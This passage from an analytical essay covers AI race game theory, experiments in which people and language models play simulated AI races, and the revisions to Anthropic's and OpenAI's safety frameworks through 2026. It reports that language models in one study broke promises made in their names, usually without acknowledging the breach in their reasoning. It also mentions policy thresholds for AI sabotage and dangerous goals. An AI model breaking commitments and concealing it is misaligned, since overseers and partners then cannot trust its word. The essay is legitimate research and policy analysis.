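*C* ≥ 0.85*W*(e^*B* − 1) / 0.30 − 1.

These formulas give the following thresholds:

| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Uncertainty (*σ*) | Pause if the rival pauses: *C* at least | Pause even if the rival races: *C* at least |
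|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first row, both countries race if *C* is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between those values, they are in an assurance game. A smaller prize or a less predictable race lowers both thresholds.

Countries of unequal strength may make different choices. If *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 and the stronger country would win 88 per cent of the time when both make the same choice, the stronger country pauses and the weaker one races to overtake it for *C* between about 1.4 and 3.6. Roussel and colleagues call this subversion.

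Even a government that believes loss of control could mean extinction may not meet the threshold of 1.6, because *C* measures how much worse loss of control is than a safe defeat that is worth nothing. A government that regards defeat as almost as bad as extinction has a *C* near zero and races. The case for a moratorium therefore depends on how much worse governments consider loss of control than defeat. Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements, new government safety institutes and polls as evidence that governments increasingly fear loss of control. In one 2023 poll, 61 per cent of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity. This evidence shows widespread concern, but not how governments would weigh it against defeat. The model also assumes that a pause makes the technology perfectly safe and that the delay itself has no downside, and both assumptions favour pausing.

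Other papers reach similar conclusions with different arguments. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and states put survival first, a race risks war as well as loss of control, so cooperation is the better strategy. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that governments may overestimate what they would gain by winning, and that racing makes their opponents more likely to race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding cumulative existential risks to a game between countries could create conditions for cooperation.

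Monitoring can sustain a pause even when each country would gain by secretly breaking it. In an example from *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for a joint pause, 3.2 for advancing undetected and 1 for an open race. A country that cheats and is caught in time ends up in the open race, so a 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the time the weaker country would need to catch up falls from 12 months to 5.7 after two years. Monitoring has to become more intensive, and after about 19 months it costs more than the countries gain from cooperating.

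### Why restraint unravels in other models

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes to the opposite conclusion: however terrible the shared catastrophe, it does not deter anyone from racing. Two rivals can each deploy a powerful AI of value *V* at a cost *I*. It works with probability *π* and otherwise causes a catastrophe that costs both of them *D*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

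first to deploy: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

second: −(1 − *π*)*D*.

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a rival compares them. Going first is better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/*π*, however large *D* is. But deployment is worth the risk in itself only if *V* exceeds [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*]/*π*. Tan calls the range of *V* between these two thresholds the "suicide region".

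Suppose that *I* = 1, *π* = 0.8, *D* = 20 and *V* = 3. Going first is worth −2.6 and going second is worth −4, so a company that expects its rival to deploy immediately will try to deploy before it. But if neither deploys, both get zero, so a company that is sure its rival will wait should wait too. The loss from a catastrophe cancels out only because Tan compares deploying now with letting the rival deploy now, and leaves out the option of both holding back. When that option is included, the suicide region is another assurance game.

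Tan defends the comparison by arguing that the race is already under way, so a rival's acceleration is the default and not something to deter. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, study the choice before the race begins. By Tan's account, they find that cooperation can be stable when the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. The two results are compatible and differ mainly in whether they assume that rivals can still influence each other.

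### What a law could change

The models differ in four assumptions: how dangerous developers believe the race is, how much they can see of each other's progress, how decisive a lead is, and whether they can respond to each other in time. In the middle range of the model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a law might only need to convince each company that the other will slow down. Below that range, it would have to make racing less profitable.

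In most of these models, greater danger makes companies more likely to hold back, but it has the opposite effect on a company that thinks it is more careful than its rival. Its gain from going first rises by *D* times the difference between the two success probabilities, an amount Tan calls the saviour premium. In the example above, the premium is 2 for a company that puts its own chance of success at 80 per cent and its rival's at 70 per cent. A law can require executives to publish test results, though it can't make them agree about the danger. A common safety standard could reduce both the real difference between companies and the premium.

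Penalties would make careless deployment more expensive whatever executives believe. Because nobody could collect after an existential catastrophe, Tan proposes that companies post money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without independent certification. Tan calculates that a liability of 2*D* would make the first company to deploy count the harm to both, but admits that no company or state could post that much. Smaller sums would still deter companies somewhat.

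A law can change visibility more easily, at least among domestic companies. Requiring companies to report internal models would shorten the time in which one could build a secret lead. Tan also warns that verification may ease competition early in a race but intensify it near the end, when a company that learns its rival is about to deploy may release an unsafe system first.

Governments could make a lead less valuable by requiring the winner to share its profits. With the numbers above, removing the incentive for premature deployment would require giving the second company about 44 per cent of the prize. If the first superintelligence brought military dominance, however, no domestic law could remove that advantage, and the winner might be powerful enough to ignore a promise to share.

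A law could also give rivals time to respond, for instance by requiring notice before a large training run or release. This would help only if responding were in their interest. In Gan's model, a race at the start of a pause can be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, even after it catches its rival cheating. The leader's threat to resume racing is then not credible, so no amount of monitoring can deter the rival.

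## Experiments with people and language models in simulated AI races

In economic models, each player chooses whatever benefits them most. Real people may be more trusting or more reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid pairs of strangers to race each other online. Other researchers have since put language models in the same game.

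### The rules of the race

Each player takes the role of a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players simultaneously choose either Safe, which moves them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moves them forward 1.5 steps. They then see each other's move, progress and accumulated risk. The race can first end after the fifth round, and it has a 0.2 probability of ending then and after each later round, so it lasts nine rounds on average and nobody knows which will be the last.

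Each round pays a few points. Two Safe players get 1 each and two Unsafe players get 2 each. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player gets 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. At the end, whoever is further ahead wins 100 points, and players who tie get 50 each. But a winner, or a player who ties, may suffer a setback that wipes out everything they earned in the race. Its probability is

*q* = maximum risk × (number of Unsafe choices / number of rounds),

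where the maximum risk is 10, 60 or 90 per cent. A player who finishes behind cannot suffer a setback, however often they chose Unsafe.

Here is an invented race under the 60 per cent maximum:

| Round | A chooses | B chooses | Points (A, B) | Total steps (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Safe | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6, 2.4 | 2, 2.5 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2, 2 | 3.5, 4 |
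| 4 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4, 0.6 | 5, 5 |
| 5 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4, 0.6 | 6.5, 6 |

If the race ends here, A wins by half a step and has 8.4 points plus the prize of 100. A chose Unsafe in three of the five rounds, so the risk of a setback is 60 × 3/5, or 36 per cent, and A's expected earnings are about 69 points. B keeps 6.6 points for certain. If A had chosen Safe in the last round, the two would have tied, each with 57 points and a 24 per cent risk of a setback, for expected earnings of about 43. A's last Unsafe move therefore raised A's expected earnings from about 43 to 69 and cut B's from about 43 to 6.6.

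If each player picks one action and keeps to it, the payoff formulas give these average earnings:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe player against a Safe one | Safe player against an Unsafe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12 | 5.4 |

When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 per cent, each player does best by matching the other, as in an assurance game. But real players can switch during the race, which makes Unsafe tempting again. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, one Unsafe move in nine rounds is enough to win. Under the 60 per cent maximum, that move carries a risk of only 6.7 per cent, so it yields an average of about 103 points, compared with 59 for staying Safe.

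### How people played

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and analysed the choices of 338. The prize of 100 points was worth £2. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent.

The researchers had preregistered two predictions, that players would be safer at 90 per cent than at 60 and that a player's attitude to risk would influence their choices. The data supported neither. Before the race, each player had picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70, and these picks did not predict who would choose Unsafe.

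The higher rate in the 10 per cent group is hard to interpret. The researchers added that group later, and 69 per cent of its members were from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group and 43 per cent in the 90 per cent group. The difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

Even so, people raced when racing was bad for both players. At 90 per cent, two players who always choose Unsafe can expect about 7 points each, compared with 59 if both always choose Safe. Players saw every move their rival made, so secrecy does not explain the racing.

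The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move. A player who would otherwise have had an even chance of choosing Unsafe had about a 70 per cent chance after the opponent chose Unsafe. Some of this link may be due to certain pairs being riskier than others from the start. In a second analysis that allowed for such differences, the estimate fell by more than half and narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

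The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player who would have had a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe when level had about a 57 per cent chance when one step behind. This estimate is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant when first-round choices are excluded. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect is slightly reversed, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns only after their registered predictions had failed, and they describe them as exploratory.

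This experiment does not show whether competition alone makes people choose the unsafe option, because every player had a rival and the rivalry never varied. The unsafe option also earned more points in each round, so some people might have chosen it even without a rival. A control group playing alone for the same rewards would help separate the desire to beat a rival from the desire to earn points.

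A setback in this game harms only the player who took the risk, whereas the argument for mandates concerns harm that everyone shares. People still chose Unsafe more than half the time, which suggests that the rewards for speed can be enough to make people take risks even without shared harm. The rules also protect the loser, which a shared catastrophe would not do. When the chance of a setback is 90 per cent, a player who starts with Safe and then copies an Unsafe rival stays half a step behind and earns about 17 points for certain, while the winner's 118 points are worth only 12 on average.

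### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player race: OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano; Google's Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite; and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The OpenAI and Google models are small, cheap versions of their makers' systems.

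Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. The Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

As the maximum risk rose, the Gemini models chose Unsafe less often, while the two GPT models showed no steady trend. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe in nearly every round at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. For a pair that sticks to one action, Unsafe gives the better outcome at the lowest risk and the worse outcome at the highest.

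Players with similar averages can behave differently. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human rate, but the opponent's last move, which best predicted people's choices, did little to predict the model's. Pham and colleagues grouped 760 human and model players by their sequences of moves and found eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 player followed one of two.

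The researchers also ran races with more than two players, using only the two GPT models. With three, four and five players respectively, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 per cent of the time. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players, but these races are a poor test of the formal prediction that more rivals mean more danger, because the payoffs also changed with the number of players and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size.

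How a language model plays also depends heavily on its instructions. Pham and colleagues found that rewriting a sentence of the prompt to describe the company's executive as risk-seeking instead of cautious raised the share of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among the people, by contrast, attitude to risk had almost no correlation with Unsafe choices (−0.015).

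It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules, but only 22 per cent of those about updating the state of the race and 17 per cent of those about expected payoffs. The seven models may well do better, but the test did not include them.

### Promises, conversation and penalties

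Players in these races could not make promises or talk to each other, and they could not be fined. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing commitment, monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdown next. The closest evidence on these measures so far comes from other games.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested whether language models keep public promises when there is no penalty for breaking them. Nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, played six standard games in groups of three to five. In one, players share a lake that collapses if they catch too many fish. Each model saw every player's announcement, including one made in its own name, and then chose its action in private. The models broke the promises made in their names in 56.6 per cent of cases, mostly for their own benefit and usually without acknowledging the breach in their written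 reasoning.

That figure probably overstates how readily the models would break promises they chose themselves. The researchers assigned the announcements and tested every possible combination, so some promises were foolish, and breaking them could help the whole group. Each game also lasted only one round, so breaking a promise could not damage a player's reputation.

Talk worked much better in a repeated game. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in a laboratory, most of them against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Without communication, cooperation with the AI was 49 per cent. A free conversation before the first round raised it to 84 per cent, and talking before every round added less than one percentage point. Nobody enforced what the players said. This supports the view that voluntary commitments can hold, since AI companies also deal with one another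 repeatedly. But GPT-5.2 began by cooperating and rarely defected first, so people who trusted it seldom lost out, and an AI company cannot count on its rivals to behave that way.

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, came closer to testing mandatory safety rules. They had GPT-4o, and separately Mistral Large, play a developer, a regulator and a user. Developing safely lowered the developer's score by 0.5 points, while an unsafe developer lost 1.5 points if the regulator enforced the rules. If the user always adopts the product, the developer scores higher on average by developing safely when the regulator enforces the rules more than a third of the time. With GPT-4o, regulators tended to enforce more often when they earned a larger reward for catching unsafe developers, but developers still mixed safe and unsafe choices. Letting users see the regulator's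 reputation encouraged strict regulation and safe development with GPT-4o, but users' trust stayed low with Mistral Large. Since the game has only one developer, it does not test whether penalties would stop a race.

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios. The models failed to choose the socially beneficial action 39 per cent of the time, and changing the game through interventions drawn from game theory improved outcomes by up to 31 per cent. The scenarios range from military escalation to medical malpractice, so the results are weak evidence about AI developers in particular.

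### Teams that play AI companies

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game in which two teams play governments and two play technology companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Unlike the players in the laboratory race, these teams could negotiate, sign agreements and act in secret.

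Company teams almost always ended up racing each other. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Some agreed to slow down but carried on in secret. Cooperation usually came only when a government nationalised a company or formed a partnership with it.

This closely resembles what advocates of mandates expect, but it is weak evidence for their view. The findings are the recollections of three facilitators, who had written records for only 17 of the games. They also helped create the game, and its designers set it up so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted, so part of the conclusion was built into the game.

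The players knew the subject. In at least ten games, more than half worked in AI development or governance, and AI companies hosted four games. But neither a team playing Microsoft for an afternoon nor a stranger racing for £2 has shareholders, a board or employees. In a real company, investors who want a return may push for speed, while a board can overrule the chief executive and worried engineers can resign.

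## How Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed from 2023 to 2026

Real developers have investors, boards and employees, and Anthropic has documented unusually fully how one such company revises its safety promises. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026, each time with a note on the changes. The policy is voluntary, so its history can be used to test the premise that a developer weakens a promise when keeping it starts to hurt the company.

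### The original promise

Version 1.0 of the policy took effect on 19 September 2023, two months after the release of Claude 2. Its if-then commitments used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew what stronger models would need. The central promise was not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. If a model became too capable for its existing safeguards, Anthropic would have to pause until it had improved them enough.

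The policy also required Anthropic to test for dangerous capabilities every three months, using tests it had chosen in advance, and to leave a sixfold margin of scaling before a model could become dangerous. After a year, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, had omitted some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the margin. It judged the added risk minimal and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility.

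### Revisions in 2024 and 2025

The next three versions kept the pause commitment but changed many of the rules around it. These are the main places where they loosened a requirement, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026):

| Version | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (15 October 2024) | Full tests every three months | Full tests every six months |
| 2.0 | A model that can copy itself and act autonomously requires ASL-3 | Such a model requires more tests and faster preparation of safeguards |
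| 2.1 (31 March 2025) | Define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards go up a level |
| 2.2 (14 May 2025) | ASL-3 security need not stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | It need not stop any sophisticated insider, or any insider working for a state |

Other changes made the policy stricter. Version 2.0 added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. Version 2.1 split it into two levels, one for models that could automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher and one for models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. It also added a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes.

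Version 2.0 came a week before Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and version 2.1 came five weeks after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The timing of version 2.2 looks worse, because it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model that had to meet it. Anthropic argued that the biological danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which they are more likely to get through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than through theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. The argument may be sound, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

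### Version 3.0

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for automating entry-level research. It added that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. If the model had crossed it, the policy would have required Anthropic to identify the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which dropped the entry-level threshold.

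Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks every developer should do.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams gain little ability to cause catastrophe |
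| Helping expert teams make new chemical or biological weapons | Extend such protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on the worst threats | Make the same argument for well-funded expert teams |
| Sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive assets | Publish the systems' capabilities, the monitoring and the level of risk | Make a strong argument that the systems will not make a later catastrophe much more likely |
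| Automating or dramatically accelerating research | Monitor all critical AI development, research stronger security, test alignment and publish the findings | Make a strong argument that neither state-backed teams nor malicious insiders gain significant help, and that the models have no dangerous goals |

Anthropic expected to meet the industry standard for known weapons and for sabotage, but made no such prediction for new weapons or automated research. It wrote of the recommendations as a whole that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also suggested that third parties should decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and which arguments are good enough. Anthropic was thus recommending a duty for the whole industry that it would not accept alone. If a government gave those third parties legal force, the result would be close to a burden-of-proof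 rule.

Version 3.0 replaces the pause commitment with a requirement that Anthropic publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for its own safety work. Anthropic calls these public goals, not hard commitments, and may change them, though it promises to try not to lower a goal merely because it cannot reach it. One goal was to build an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for finding them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

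Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report that sets out the dangers of its models and explains whether the benefits justify them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether to go ahead. If a major part of their case is that rivals' models pose similar dangers, they need the approval of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company, and the trust will elect a majority of the board. The approval requirement makes it harder to use competition as an excuse, because executives must persuade people outside management.

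An outside reviewer must examine any Risk Report that covers models over the automated-research threshold and omits information readers need to judge the risk. The reviewer sees a nearly complete version and may publish criticism, but cannot block a release. Anthropic ran trial reviews before this rule applied. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the first report's section on automated research and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions.

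Anthropic promises to delay in only two cases, both described in an appendix on competitors. In the first, it has or will soon have a model over the automated-research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, and Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards match theirs. If just one competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

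In the appendix, Anthropic does not promise to delay when a competitor is close behind and that competitor's safeguards are weak or unknown, which is when a race is most dangerous. The appendix therefore works as a competitor clause, like the one in OpenAI's framework. Promising to hold back if everyone else does is a sensible strategy in an assurance game, but Anthropic requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor and is free to continue if it cannot get it.

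### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic attributed the new approach to "a collective action problem". It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the world could end up less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

In Gan's model, by contrast, catastrophe becomes less likely when one developer nearly halts. But all developers in the model are equally careful, while Anthropic's argument holds only if its rivals are less careful than it is. Other developers may well believe that Anthropic is less careful than they are.

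Anthropic gave three further reasons in its post on the rewrite. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biological tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before they finished. Second, government had moved slowly, and US policy had come to favour competitiveness over safety. Third, one company might be unable to provide the highest safeguards. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

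Critics of the rewrite replied that Anthropic's staff had described the policy as binding. The promise to delay had seemed to apply whatever rivals did, and critics objected to adding an exception once the promise might become hard to keep. If people joined the company or thought legislation could wait because of that promise, they had relied on a commitment Anthropic could withdraw.

Defenders answered that the commitments could be useful without being unbreakable, because their purpose was largely political. Company practices would become the legal minimum if support for regulation was strong, and might be the best that anyone could get if it was weak. Defenders also argued that openly withdrawing a promise is better than silently breaking it.

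Anthropic's openness about the change does have practical value. The company could have filled in ASL-4 and ASL-5 with safeguards that were easy to provide, which would have preserved the promise on paper, and outsiders might never have known how little remained of it. Anthropic says it rejected this option because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. But this defence leaves out the option of keeping the promise. Openness also doesn't help a rival deciding whether to slow down, because the rival could give up its lead before Anthropic announced that it had changed its mind.

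### Which explanation fits best

Anthropic's own account suggests that competitive pressure explains the change, as does chief science officer Jared Kaplan's remark to TIME about competitors "blazing ahead". The company's later behaviour is consistent with this explanation. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-resourced developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions. ASL-3 is also consistent with it, because Anthropic introduced those safeguards alone and reported that the burden was reasonable, but gave up the commitment that could have been far more burdensome.

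Two things weaken this explanation. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, pausing while careless rivals went ahead, had "not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise in anticipation of pressure from rivals. A company also has reason to blame its rivals, because that sounds better than admitting it wanted the revenue.

Ambiguous thresholds explain many of the smaller revisions, but not why Anthropic dropped the pause. The difficulty with Opus 4.6 just before the rewrite is good evidence that the ambiguity mattered. But when Anthropic was unsure whether its models had crossed the biological threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, and it could have treated the pause the same way. The ASL-3 safeguards were available and affordable, whereas a precautionary pause would have meant stopping work on the company's main product because of an inconclusive test.

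The lack of regulation is hard to separate from competition, because a rule binding every developer would have removed the disadvantage of pausing. Yet Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause after California, New York and the European Union had begun requiring developers to publish safety frameworks. Those requirements increased disclosure but did not stop a rival from racing, so if the lack of regulation is to blame, the missing regulation was a limit on every developer.

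The promise was also badly designed. Anthropic had committed itself to safeguards that it had not defined and that one company might be unable to build, so a pause could have lasted indefinitely. Poor design also explains the missed test deadline and the long series of procedural changes. But a pause is meant to cover the period when safeguards are not ready. The design flaw made the promise harder to keep than Anthropic had expected, and the prospect of rivals continuing made keeping it seem pointless. Competition without a common rule is therefore the best explanation for why Anthropic dropped the pause, while the revisions of 2024 and 2025 resulted more from ambiguity and poor design.

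### From version 3.1 to version 3.4

Later revisions loosened the policy in some ways and tightened it in others, which suggests that competition was not the only cause. Version 3.1, on 2 April 2026, added that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" even where the appendix on competitors did not require it. This seems meant to reassure critics, but it creates no obligation. Version 3.2, four weeks later, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and veto the choice of reviewers.

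Version 3.3, on 26 May, rewrote the threshold for new biological weapons. Previously, a model met it by giving significant help towards weapons far deadlier than COVID-19. Now the model has to do more, replacing a kind of expertise that only a few hundred specialists have, but the weapon need only be about as harmful as COVID-19.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It entitles at least 200 employees to a fully unredacted Risk Report, down from all staff with regular clearance. It also revised the automated-research threshold, which a developer can now meet in two ways. The first is if its models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is if Anthropic could "observe or expect" AI progress at twice both the rate it would expect without significant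 help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it had seen without such help. The second also requires that automation plausibly account for much of the doubling and that further acceleration seem likely.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Two such years produce an 81-fold gain, which a developer moving at double the rate would achieve in 12 months. Under version 3.4, AI that only offsets a slowdown from other causes does not count, however much it helps.

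METR later found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after this clarification. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of that date posed little catastrophic risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, had expected developers to modify a threshold or find a way around it if a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he argued that they should honour thresholds even then, because that is what a commitment means.

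### The threshold of November 2026

Anthropic's public Risk Report of August 2026 put the acceleration from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two but it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by July.

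By then Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it had to describe its risks to investors in a filing called an S-1. In the first version, on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it might "imminently meet" its threshold. On 9 November it wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though Anthropic was uncertain about this. The next day, in a second amendment, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

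These successive admissions appeared in a document for which a company is legally answerable to investors, whereas the more reassuring August report was voluntary. That difference may slightly favour legal duties to disclose, but new evidence had also accumulated since the summer. On 5 November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took this as a sign that fully self-improving AI might be less than a year away. Outsiders could not check much of METR's reasoning. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds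 that it could help other developers move faster.

Meeting the threshold did not automatically require Anthropic to slow down. The policy calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive records of AI development that AI systems search for threats, systematic alignment tests, and better internal searches for jailbreaks. Anthropic must report on all of this, and an outside party must review the reports. Under the 2025 versions, the company could not have trained or deployed a model over the corresponding threshold without adequate safeguards.

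Only two promises to delay, both in the appendix on competitors, could force Anthropic to slow down. One applies only if Anthropic has a clear lead, and the other only if its competitors have strong safeguards. As Zinner pointed out, Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or when it expected them, so outsiders cannot tell whether it considers either promise in force.

Anthropic had already begun some of the required work. It had launched the security projects by April and finished the jailbreak system in October, and Amodei reported that embedded evaluators had started work. In the November filing, the company wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would publish further reports. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

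The filing also shows how much Anthropic could lose by stopping. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concluded that automating AI research was the company's core business plan and that it expected to lose to its rivals if this failed. It also concluded that, apart from embedded evaluators, Anthropic would pace development only if the whole industry did. At the price range in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's own share sale would raise about $56 billion to $63 billion. Even so, CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic was holding back its latest model to develop new protections, and that Amodei might extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

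## Weakened, late and missed commitments at other AI developers

Anthropic may be an unusual case, because it had promised more than its rivals and so had more to take back. But other developers have made promises too, and in July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such promises once they became inconvenient. They argued that the investors and suppliers of computing power who pay for billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate promises that reduce returns. Gallagher recalls this argument in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Drawing on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks breaches of AI companies' safety policies, Gallagher concludes that commitments do seem to give way when they conflict with releasing a model. However, a watchdog has less reason to record the promises that companies keep, and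 they have kept several.

The evidence that competition led a company to weaken, delay or miss a commitment is strongest where the company cites its rivals, or where keeping the commitment would have delayed a product. A rival's recent release is weaker evidence, because some developer is nearly always releasing something. If a developer has four rivals and each releases a major model every three months, on unrelated schedules, the chance that at least one released a model in the previous 30 days is about 80 per cent.

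### OpenAI's rewrite of its Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the first version of its safety framework in December 2023. It graded each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, and OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), was published on 15 April 2025 and has only two levels. A model with High capability, which makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability, which creates an unprecedented route to severe harm, needs safeguards even during development. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

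Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing high-risk models, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above medium. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the old rating used for release decisions took safeguards into account, while the new levels describe what the model could do without them.

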